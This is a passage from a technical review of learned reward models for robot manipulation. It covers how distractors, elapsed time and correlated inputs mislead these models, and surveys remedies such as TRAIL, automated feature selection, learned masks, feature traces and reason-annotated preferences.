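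On a real arm, again with DSRL, Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. RoboReward's raised it to 55%. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% success with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

The results for folding a towel are less encouraging. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in seven tasks, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged 0.81. On the towel task it scored 0.58, the same as a simple method based on the policy's uncertainty, so a general model can also perform poorly on a task whose features are hard to list.

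### Elapsed time as a distractor

Labelling progress as t/T makes elapsed time a distractor, even though no camera shows it. Time and progress rise together in a successful demonstration, so a model can fit the labels by estimating how long the video has been running.

Even advocates of raw inputs remove a cue by hand when they know it is misleading. Robometer always receives eight frames, so a video's length cannot indicate its quality. *AnyviewMeter* (2026), which adapts Robometer to several cameras, reverses, freezes or steps back some training clips because a model could otherwise fit the labels from the position of the frame alone.

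The countermeasures have worked only partly. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots that sometimes failed, dropped things or undid their own work. They marked when each part of the task was completed and when it was undone. Where the state of the task diverged from elapsed time, nearly two thirds of the models gave scores that mostly followed time.

The 4-billion-parameter Robometer detected 26% of the moments when the task state got worse, and the RoboReward model of the same size detected 4%. For each model that detected at least half of these moments, at least three in four of the setbacks it reported were false alarms.

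This also affects how to interpret a popular benchmark measure, the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Robometer scores 0.94 on it in its own paper, but a model that output only the elapsed time would score 1. The ordering scores in the table above are better evidence because they compare outcomes.

Final scores were more reliable in the new test too. Attempts that Robometer or RoboReward rated in the top tenth were about twice as likely to be fully completed as randomly selected ones. Such a model can already help choose between finished attempts. A policy that trains on the score at every step needs a more reliable score, because it will find situations where the score rises without any progress.

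Scale has so far helped less than hoped. The larger RoboReward model graded videos more accurately than the smaller one, but Liang, Lin and colleagues found that larger models in the same series tracked changes in the task about as well as smaller ones. If every label rises with time, adding similar examples doesn't teach a model to distinguish progress from the passage of time.

### New robots, surroundings and cameras

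Another way to handle distractors is to vary them during training. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes a progress model trained partly on edited images, with irrelevant objects added or removed, other objects recoloured, backgrounds changed or part of the view covered. Each edited image keeps its original progress label, which trains the model to ignore irrelevant inputs, as implicit masking does.

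Someone still has to decide which edits are irrelevant. The rules for this model forbid removing any object that matters for the task or placing new objects next to the gripper or the target. The edited images therefore don't show a distracting object right beside the correct one.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of changed conditions, with 2,792 trajectories from 35 two-armed tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots. It tests each model under standard conditions, with a different robot, and with a different scene, lighting and clutter. One measure is how often a successful attempt gets a higher final score than a failed attempt at the same task, across all such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

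| Model | Standard | Different robot | Different surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Flora | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Robometer | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 86% | 87% | 80% |
| Robo-Dopamine (8B) | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| ProcVLM | 83% | 84% | 72% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model, and Flora is a reward model trained to grade partial outcomes and single steps. The last three models also received one demonstration of each task under standard conditions. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model scored only 31%, 32% and 27%, probably in part because it can assign just five grades and this measure counts ties as errors.

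Changing the robot hardly affected this measure, even though the arm fills much of the image. This supports giving the reward model everything, since one worry about raw video is that the model rewards the look of a familiar arm. Some other abilities did decline with the new robot. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for tracking progress through repeated, similar-looking actions fell from 90 to 78.

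New surroundings reduced performance more for the models that had received a demonstration. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these models' judgements still depended on how the demonstration looked. The edited training images may have helped Robo-Dopamine 2.0, whose correlation between progress estimates and time fell by 2 points in the new surroundings, compared with 11 for its predecessor, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

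The camera view can also affect the learned reward. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two camera views of the same simulated attempts. Between the views, the total reward changed by 18.5% for ReWiND, an earlier progress model, and by 3.2% for a new model designed to separate task-relevant changes from other changes.

Extra camera views can help when the reward model has a way to combine them. Liang, Lin and colleagues gave six models additional cameras. They report single-camera results for five models that have a separate input for each camera, and all five improved with the extra views, which made up for a main camera that couldn't show the decisive event. Flora, which received all the views tiled into one image, did not improve.

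*RoboValue* changes the scene, lighting and clutter together, so nobody can tell how much of a drop comes from irrelevant objects. For general-purpose reward models, there seems to be no test that adds only irrelevant objects and then compares the policies trained on the resulting rewards. There also seems to be none that hides the arm from the video. Tien and colleagues ran distractor experiments, but on much smaller reward models.

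### When the policy opens the wrong drawer

A model that receives the whole scene can reward the right action on the wrong object. In *RoboValue*, Liu and colleagues paired the video of a successful attempt with the correct instruction and with one that named a different object. Robometer gave the correct instruction the larger gain in only 54% of cases, where chance is 50%, and Flora did so in 81%.

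In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with the upper drawer already partly open, and trained its policy to maximise Robometer's estimate of success. Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. When they trained on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose slightly more and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Training with RoboReward caused the same problem as training with Robometer.

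Two common checks would have missed this, since success went up and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. The explanation lies in how training shifts the policy. When a penalty β (beta) keeps the policy close to where it started, the share of attempts with a given outcome changes roughly as

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (mean reward of that outcome − mean reward of all attempts) / β)

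Any outcome with an above-average reward therefore becomes more common. Before the robot was trained, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, must have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced these with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

The repair that Luo and colleagues found works much like a mask. After each attempt they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. The upper drawer then always looked untouched, so opening it earned nothing. They ran the resulting policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row:

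| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from removing the information about the other objects. A cruder rule, which cancels the reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. Models that work from video were supposed to make that kind of access to object states unnecessary.

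## The case for finding the relevant inputs from the data

Putting the unnamed objects back, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers, works only when something already identifies the object that matters, and a designer needs the same knowledge to list the inputs. Some researchers instead try to work out from the data what is irrelevant. If the demonstrations differ from the robot's attempts before either the expert or the robot has started the task, that difference can hardly be part of the task. And if a quantity has no statistical connection to the expert's behaviour, the reward probably doesn't depend on it.

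Finding the relevant inputs from the data is most attractive when the input is a camera image, because nobody can list every irrelevant detail in one, such as shadows or scratches on the gripper. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRAIL, which trains a discriminator on images to ignore such details without anyone specifying them.

### Why distractors gain influence as the robot improves

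Early in training, the robot cannot lift a block and the expert can, so the discriminator can separate them by the block's height. As the robot gets better at lifting, height separates them less well. The discriminator is still trained for accuracy, so its output comes to depend on whatever differences remain, relevant or not. The robot's improvement therefore makes the reward less informative.

In the earlier example of the slow arm, the robot could remove the difference by slowing down too. It cannot change the brightness of the recordings or where objects stood at the start. Suppose some extra blocks lie on the table and the discriminator recognises the exact layouts from the demonstrations. None of the robot's frames has one of those layouts, so the expert's share pE is 0 for every frame the robot can produce. The reward, log(1 + pE/pA), is then log 1 = 0 whether or not the robot lifts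 the block.

Żołna and colleagues imitated this extreme case with a fixed reward of 1 for every frame from the expert and 0 for every frame from the robot. The robot still learned something, presumably because its training also used stored demonstrations. When it had to lift a lone block, it scored about half as much as with TRAIL. With two extra blocks on the table, it scored less than 5 out of a possible 200.

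Making the discriminator less flexible is unlikely to prevent this, because it has to locate the target block to reward lifting, and a network that can locate one block can locate the others. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped slightly but still failed when there were extra objects. They also argue that strong restrictions of this kind can backfire, since irrelevant cues are often easier to learn.

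### Constraining sets and early stopping

TRAIL uses two additional sets of frames, called constraining sets, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot's attempts. The two sets should differ only in irrelevant features. By default, Żołna and colleagues use the first 10 frames of every demonstration and attempt. Neither the demonstrator nor the robot has done much by then, so a discriminator that can distinguish the two sets must be using the layout, the lighting or the look of the gripper.

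Each update of the discriminator has three steps:

1. Take a batch of ordinary frames and compute the discriminator's usual objective, here called G(ordinary).
2. Take a batch from the constraining sets and measure the accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the expert's frames with D of at least 0.5, and the robot's frames with D below 0.5.
3. If the accuracy is below one half, adjust the discriminator to increase G(ordinary). If it is one half or more, adjust it to increase G(ordinary) − G(early), where G(early) is the same objective computed on the constraining sets.

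The minus sign reverses the usual training on the early frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever allowed it to classify them. A discriminator that has memorised the layouts classifies all the early frames correctly, and the reversed term lowers its accuracy to chance. One that relies on the height of the target block can't do better than chance on these frames anyway, because nobody has lifted anything yet.

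The extra blocks stay visible to the discriminator throughout. TRAIL resembles implicit masking in this respect, but it uses a set of frames instead of a list of irrelevant inputs.

Żołna and colleagues also restart an attempt early, once the discriminator's output has stayed above the attempt's median for 10 steps in a row. Otherwise, when the robot succeeds reliably, its frames look like the expert's, and the discriminator can tell them apart only by distractors. Restarting early keeps successful frames rare in the robot's data, which keeps pE/pA, and therefore the reward, high for those frames.

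With this rule and without the constraining sets, a Jaco arm reached human performance on all three tasks tested: lifting a block, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but no single number suited every task.

### Lifting a block with two others on the table

All the experiments used a simulated Jaco or Sawyer arm. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a hand controller. A test attempt lasted 200 steps and earned one point for each step in which the task was solved. Żołna and colleagues trained on the discriminator's reward alone, whereas Zhu and colleagues combined their discriminator with a hand-written reward.

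The first four tasks had no deliberately added distractors: lifting and stacking blocks with the Sawyer, and stacking a banana and inserting an object with the Jaco. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four, and ordinary adversarial imitation failed. The ordinary method improved with early stopping but still did worse than TRAIL on every task and never learned insertion. The same reinforcement learning algorithm, given the true success signal in place of a learned reward, solved only lifting. That signal stays at 0 until the task is done, so it gives no guidance along the way.

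The main comparison adds two blocks to the lifting task that have nothing to do with it. The baseline is adversarial imitation with early stopping, which differs from TRAIL only in having no constraining sets. Data augmentation means randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the discriminator's images, cropping and rotating them, and adding noise. The numbers are approximate and give the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs:

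| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Baseline | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks | Baseline | 30 | 5 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With augmentation, adding the extra blocks eliminated most of the baseline's reward but did not reduce TRAIL's. Without augmentation, both methods failed when the extra blocks were present, so the constraining sets were not enough alone. Augmentation probably stops the discriminator from memorising individual images, but it doesn't change how the blocks are arranged, which would explain why the baseline still failed when augmentation was used.

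Żołna and colleagues concluded that the baseline's discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Two further experiments support this. In one, they started the robot's training attempts from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the layout no longer revealed whether a frame came from a demonstration or from the robot. The baseline then did much better, even though the test attempts still used new positions. In the other, they recorded 25 demonstrations and kept them out of training. The baseline's discriminator gave outputs near 1 for the demonstrations it had been trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified the new ones as the robot's. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar outputs for both.

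TRAIL also worked despite a change in the robot's appearance. Żołna and colleagues changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations to imitate the wear on a real robot after data collection. The baseline got worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the expert.

Żołna and colleagues also tested a cruder remedy, training a very small discriminator on top of an image network with fixed random weights, which makes the exact layout of the table harder to detect. Combined with early stopping, this method did better with the extra blocks than a policy that copied the expert's actions, but clearly worse than TRAIL. Some of the protection against distractors can therefore come from limiting the visual detail available to the discriminator.

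### What the designer still has to know

According to Żołna and colleagues, TRAIL needs no knowledge of the possible spurious correlations, and indeed nobody had to specify the extra blocks for the discriminator. But the designer still has to choose the constraining sets, and using early frames assumes that nothing relevant to the task happens in them. Żołna and colleagues accept that some assumption is necessary, citing research on causality according to which data alone cannot, in general, separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

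The assumption was easy to satisfy in the tasks Żołna and colleagues used. Between 1 and 20 early frames worked well. Performance declined gradually with more, probably because later frames contain purposeful movement, which the discriminator then learns to ignore. Frames of the expert's robot and the learning robot both moving at random worked about as well as early frames on the hardest version of the lifting task, which had extra blocks and a differently coloured gripper. Collecting them requires extra recordings and access to the expert's setup. Żołna and colleagues do not try to automate the choice of frames for every task, and they note that suitable sets may be impossible to construct if conditions shift over time.

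Early frames also show only differences that exist from the start. If the demonstrator's software raises the elbow on the way to the block, neither the first ten frames nor random movements would show that motion. TRAIL would therefore probably do little to stop a discriminator from rewarding the elbow's posture, whereas the object-centric inputs of Zhu and colleagues exclude it. Żołna and colleagues did not compare TRAIL with a discriminator restricted to object positions.

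Researchers who train language models have adopted a similar idea. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer so that superficial features change and the substance stays roughly the same. The reward model is then trained to treat the two versions as a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie corresponds to P = 0.5, which holds only when the two rewards are equal, so the model learns to ignore what changed. The tied pairs made the reward model considerably more robust. They serve the same purpose as TRAIL's early frames, and here too the criterion for what is superficial comes from outside the data, in this case from the language model.

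*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach. Its reward model separates the factors that determine an answer's quality from those that don't, such as length, and filters out the latter.

### Building reward features from a long list

In TRAIL, the network learns its own features. An older line of work, which goes back to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), starts from a long list of candidate features and keeps only those that help explain the demonstrations. That paper's algorithm, FIRL, takes a large collection of simple component features and joins the relevant ones with "and" and "not". For a driver on a highway, a constructed feature might be "fast and not near a police car", which a weighted sum of the two components could not express.

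Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on simulated highway driving with many irrelevant components. One expert drove at an average speed of 2.41. FIRL's policy averaged 2.31, while a method that fitted a weighted sum to all the components averaged 1.07 because its policy soon slowed to the lowest speed. A third method, which built new features differently and started from a speed feature known to be relevant, matched the expert's average speed exactly, but its policy sometimes drove fast in the right-hand lane, which the expert avoided doing. The same researchers later replaced the logical rules with a smooth function that also estimates each feature's relevance (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*).

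A domain expert still has to list every component that might influence the reward, as Choi and Kim acknowledged two years later in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method constructed only four features in a grid world where FIRL produced 21. The true reward there depended on the distances to the nearest objects of two colours, and two of the four features described exactly those distances. The other two involved a third colour, which did not affect the true reward, so even this compact reward contained a distractor.

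### Ranking candidates by a correlation

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automatically generate a list of candidate features from all the numbers in the state, their squares and their pairwise products. A state of d numbers gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which would be 209 for the 19 numbers in the coffee-mug example of Hwang and colleagues. The reason for stopping at squares and products is that maximum-entropy learning matches the robot's average features to the expert's, so if the features include all these candidates, the robot's states will have the same means, spreads and correlations as the expert's.

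To choose among the candidates, Baimukashev and colleagues would ideally test which ones go along with a high reward. The reward is unknown, but the maximum-entropy formula offers a substitute. Its logarithm is

log P(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

and Z is the same for every trajectory. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability therefore differs from its total reward only by a constant. The selection then works as follows:

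1. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every recorded state and adding up the bumps.
2. Add the logarithms of these estimates along each demonstration to get an approximate log P(τ).
3. Add up each candidate feature along each demonstration.
4. Test each candidate separately for a correlation with log P(τ), and keep the highest-scoring ones.
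5. Learn the weights of the selected features by ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The score in step 4 is an F-statistic. For a single candidate with correlation r across n demonstrations, the standard formula is

F = (n − 2) × r² / (1 − r²)

With 200 demonstrations, a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 66 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 2. Scoring every candidate input takes very little computing because it doesn't require training a policy.

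Baimukashev and colleagues tried this on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and swinging the tip of a two-link chain above a certain height (Acrobot). The 100 to 200 demonstrations for each came from policies trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward over 10 test runs, where higher is better:

| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
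|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by correlation | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selection clearly beat the full list on CartPole. On the other two tasks, it made almost no difference to the reward, but the states the robot visited resembled the expert's more closely with the selected features. The hand-picked features did poorly on CartPole and Acrobot even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error, which is a useful warning to designers. But these tasks have no obvious equivalent of "the distance from the gripper to the block", so hand-picking may be harder for them than for manipulation.

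### A reward that people can read

A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), extended the candidate features to products of three numbers. It also improved the estimate of log P(τ) by accounting for how common each transition between states is, whereas the earlier version had treated the states as independent. Finally, it added some trajectories from a barely trained policy, labelled as improbable.

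Poor trajectories may help identify relevant features that good demonstrations miss. If every demonstrator keeps a cup upright, its tilt hardly varies, and a quantity that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. Selecting features only from good demonstrations could therefore drop tilt, although low variance can also indicate that the demonstrator cares about a feature. Examples in which the cup tips over would supply the missing variation.

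The tests used four simulated walking robots from a standard benchmark. AIRL in the table below is a variant of adversarial imitation designed to recover a reusable reward function:

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,222 | 1,681 |
| Features made by hand | 4,991 | 1,233 | 975 | 1,095 |
| Standard adversarial imitation | 2,186 | 872 | 628 | −389 |
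| AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| Selected features | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| Expert | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |

Rewards built from the selected features outperformed the other learned rewards on every task, with 10 to 20 weights compared with 609 for the adversarial methods. However, the researchers considered a reward with every candidate feature impractical and left it out of the comparison. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from dropping candidates and how much from including squares and products as features.

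Because the reward is a short formula, a person can read and edit it. In the reward learned for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a plane, several terms include forward speed. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight of one of these terms, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17. When they halved the weight, the speed fell to 0.09. Over 150 trajectories, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward.

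The formula also contains a bonus for the product of two joint or body angles, although the true reward depends only on forward movement and effort. The angles may be standing in for quantities missing from the state, such as the motor forces. They may also just describe how this particular expert ran, which would make the bonus equivalent to the elbow term. A candidate's score measures only how well it predicts that a trajectory is typical of the demonstrations, which also reflect the demonstrator's habits. Selection can therefore remove accidental correlations that come from having few demonstrations, but not systematic habits.

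None of the seven tasks involves handling an object. Baimukashev and colleagues also name the lack of image inputs, real robots and human demonstrations as limitations. The approach looks promising for manipulation tasks where object positions are already available as numbers, but these experiments do not include one.

### Learned masks for policies

More recent work learns a mask during training, though in the clearest example the mask applies to the policy's inputs and there is no reward model. Distractors also cause problems for policies that imitate actions directly from images. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes these policies as vulnerable to spurious correlations and lists several remedies based on masks or on marking regions of the image.

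*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) multiplies the state s by a square matrix of weights M before passing it to the policy. The weights in each row of M add up to 1, so giving more weight to one input means giving less to the others. The training objective is still only to predict the expert's actions.

A small example shows why this can suppress a distractor. Let the expert act on input s₁, and let s₂ be a distractor equal to s₁ plus some random noise. If a row gives s₂ a weight of w, the policy receives

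(1 − w) × s₁ + w × (s₁ + noise) = s₁ + w × noise

The error in the predicted action is smallest when w is 0, so training moves the weight to s₁. This works because the distractor predicts the action less reliably than the relevant input does.

Parekh and colleagues trained policies for three tasks in simulation, with 100 to 150 demonstrations each, and for three tasks on a real UR10 arm, with 20 to 25 each. TransMASK had the highest success rate on all six in the scenes used for training. With a different table and different lighting in simulation, every method's success fell by at least 45%, and TransMASK still did best in nearly every comparison. The size of its advantage is unclear because the paper's abstract gives a gain of at least 30% in changed conditions, while its introduction gives about 9%. The method needs inputs that separate relevant from irrelevant information, such as a bounding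 box for each object. Parekh and colleagues warn that in small datasets the mask can keep irrelevant inputs that correlate with the actions by chance.

A mask learned this way would need changes to suit a reward model. TransMASK keeps the robot's own state, which a policy needs but a reward model may be better off without. The training signal also differs. Competition between inputs favours the most reliable predictor, and in the lifting task of Żołna and colleagues, the layout of the irrelevant blocks was the best way to tell the expert's frames from the robot's. A discriminator with such a mask might put all its weight on those blocks. Hwang and colleagues train a reward model with masks, but the masks come from a language model.

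### Inputs that always change together

All these methods need the relevant and irrelevant inputs to come apart somewhere in the data. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, explain what happens to a policy when they don't. Suppose a person teaches a robot to grasp a cup, and a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of it. If c and b are the positions of the cup and the bowl, measured from left to right, the robot could reach for

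(1 − w) × c + w × (b + 10)

In the demonstrations, b + 10 always equals c, so every value of w fits them perfectly, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not narrow down w. If the bowl later stands 30 cm to the left of the cup, a robot with w = 0.5 misses the cup by 10 cm. A reward that is a weighted sum of features has the same problem whenever two features rise and fall together in everything the expert and the robot do.

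*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) includes four simulated manipulation tasks that pose this problem for reward models. Each scene contains two cubes that differ in size and colour, and the intended reward depends only on size. If the larger cube always has the same colour, a correlation test would give size and colour the same score. TRAIL's early frames would not help either, because the cubes look the same in the demonstrations and in the robot's attempts.

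Dai and colleagues conclude that the person has to supply the missing information. Their method, CIVIL, trains a policy rather than a reward model. The demonstrator sticks small markers on the relevant objects and names them aloud. Software blacks out everything else in the training images, and the policy learns from what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor speech.

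In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that the training demonstrations showed only at the left and right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Dai and colleagues also gave ten people five minutes per method to teach a real arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each participant recorded about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and about 11 without. Policies trained on seven minutes of this data succeeded in more than 77% of trials with CIVIL and about 40% with plain imitation.

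## The case for asking people which features matter

Dai and colleagues had people mark the relevant objects because the demonstrations alone could not identify them. The same argument applies to reward models, since a demonstration shows what to do and a comparison shows which attempt went better, but neither shows why. The person who gave the demonstration or comparison usually knows why, so some researchers ask them which features matter.

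The most direct way to ask people which features matter is to show them a list and have them tick the relevant ones. Pragmatic Feature Preferences, a 2024 method, does this and also has people compare two examples on each feature they ticked. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adapts it as a baseline. Ticking features works only if the right feature is on the list. If a feature is missing, people could in principle rate it numerically in many situations, but Bobu and colleagues point out that this would take a very large number of ratings and that people are unreliable at giving them. Most of the methods below ask people for something easier.

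### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let people teach a missing feature with their hands. Suppose a robot carries a cup over a laptop, its reward depends only on the cup's tilt and its height above the table, and a person pushes the arm aside. The method, FERL for short, then works as follows:

1. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push. One way is to compare the push with the gentlest one that would have changed those features by the same amount. A hard sideways shove barely changes the height, and a light tap would have done the same, so the known features explain the shove badly.
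2. If the explanation is too poor, the robot asks for feature traces. The person places the robot's hand where the missing feature is strongest, here right above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature no longer matters, here about 30 cm to the side. They repeat this at different heights and in different directions.
3. A small neural network learns the feature φ from the traces.
4. The robot adds φ to its list with a weight of 0 and then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

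In step 3, the network trains on pairs of states. Within a trace, the feature should be higher in the earlier state, and the network learns to predict this with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the feature's values in place of rewards.

The training objective has two parts:

loss = ordering loss + λ × equivalence loss

The ordering loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs within a trace, where P is the predicted probability of the correct order. The equivalence loss treats the starting points of all traces as ties, and likewise their end points, so that the feature has the same scale in every trace. The weight λ sets how much the ties count. A trace of 31 recorded states, the average in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces contain 4,650.

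A trace isolates one feature and deliberately starts in a place the robot should avoid, which a demonstration rarely passes through.

The network's raw state consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to learn from positions and orientation together, which they attribute to spurious correlations in the raw state, so they gave the network only one or the other. The network learned the fine detail of their most complex feature, which penalises passing over or between two objects, only when it had a shorter list of inputs. Even when a person taught each feature separately, the researchers had to mask some inputs by hand.

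One experiment compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a real Jaco arm, with one feature missing from the list. The baseline received both the raw state and the known features. An expert provided up to ten traces for FERL and up to ten demonstrations, each about twice as long, for the baseline. Averaged over 10,000 random arm positions, FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the baseline's at every amount of data. FERL's error also kept falling with more traces, while the baseline's showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

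In the longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues also built the whole reward from scratch. They gave FERL up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, and gave the baseline ten to thirty demonstrations. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the baseline eventually learned it well too, but FERL did better when the reward depended on two or three features.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because they couldn't use the real one during the pandemic. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. When one feature was missing, rewards that used the novices' features still beat the baseline, even though the baseline used expert demonstrations from the real arm. When all the features came from novices, the advantage was no longer reliable, presumably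 because errors in several features added up.

Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach, so their study doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what the robot is missing. They also acknowledge that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving the robot's arm. Their baseline had no pretraining, so the results give little evidence of how feature traces would compare with current reward models such as Robometer.

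### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A feature trace can itself be ambiguous. When a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm also changes its posture, takes a longer path and moves relative to everything else on the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion doesn't change, only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable.

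Edits can also express preferences that no arm movement could, such as keeping a cup that stands on the table away from the laptop. The researchers use an extended-reality system with a virtual robot, where the person can also swap an empty cup for a full one.

They tested several models on these edits. For each object, the relational model receives the hand's relative position and distance, the object's type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It scores each object separately and combines the scores so that the highest one dominates. Moving the laptop 20 cm to the left changes this input just as moving the hand 20 cm to the right does, so the model can learn from either kind of trace. The inputs are again hand-picked and object-centric, and they don't include joint angles.

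The most informative test placed a cup next to the laptop, although only the laptop mattered. When the traces came from moving the robot, its hand moved away from both objects at once. None of the four models, including FERL's, learned that the feature concerned the laptop, and all of them gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup had stood. When the traces came from moving the laptop, the relational model learned nearly the right feature and applied it correctly to a laptop in a new place.

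The other models learned less from the same edits. FERL's network failed to connect the feature with the laptop. Two graph models, which infer the relations between objects from the raw geometry, marked too large an area as bad. So the right kind of feedback was not enough without suitable inputs. The graph models did better when the laptop mattered only while the robot carried an open cup. When the cup was closed, the feature should have been zero everywhere, and their error was close to zero.

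Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and measured how accurate the learned feature was, without training a robot on it. They plan a user study on how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

### Giving a reason for each preference

People comparing two clips can add a short reason for their choice. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses reasons such as "the cube is larger" to determine which part of the reward may explain the choice.

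A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, converts the task description into a list of numbers, the vector θ (theta), and converts the reason into another vector ψ (psi). A trainable network converts each trajectory into a vector v of the same length. The trajectory's reward is the inner product v · θ, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits v into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

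v(reason) = (v · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ

v(rest) = v − v(reason)

The reward splits in the same way, into v(reason) · θ and v(rest) · θ.

Take vectors of just two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). Let the preferred trajectory have v = (3, 2) and the other v = (1, 0). The reason parts of their rewards are 3 and 1, and the remaining parts are 2 and 0. Two losses act on these numbers:

- The reason loss is the usual −log P from the Bradley–Terry formula, computed from the reason parts alone. A lead of 2 gives P = 88%, and training tries to increase it.
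- The consistency loss is the squared difference between the remaining parts, here (2 − 0)² = 4. Training tries to reduce it to zero, so that nothing outside the stated reason can explain the choice.

Another term keeps the reason part from making up the entire reward. In a looser variant of the consistency loss, the difference in the reason parts only has to exceed the difference in the rest of the reward.

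The consistency loss works much like implicit masking, except that a sentence replaces the list of irrelevant inputs. It also seems to account for most of the benefit. Without it, average accuracy in the two-task test below fell from 87% to 73% once the colours changed, close to the 71% of a model trained without reasons.

The test uses the four cube tasks mentioned earlier, in which the robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger cube. In training, the larger cube is always red when the robot picks up or pulls, and always blue when it pushes or places. In the test, the colours are the other way round. Each task has 1,000 training comparisons when the model reads the state (which includes the colour, size and position of each cube) and 500 when it reads images. The table shows how often the reward model chose the right trajectory for picking up the larger cube:

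| Training | States, usual colours | States, swapped | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
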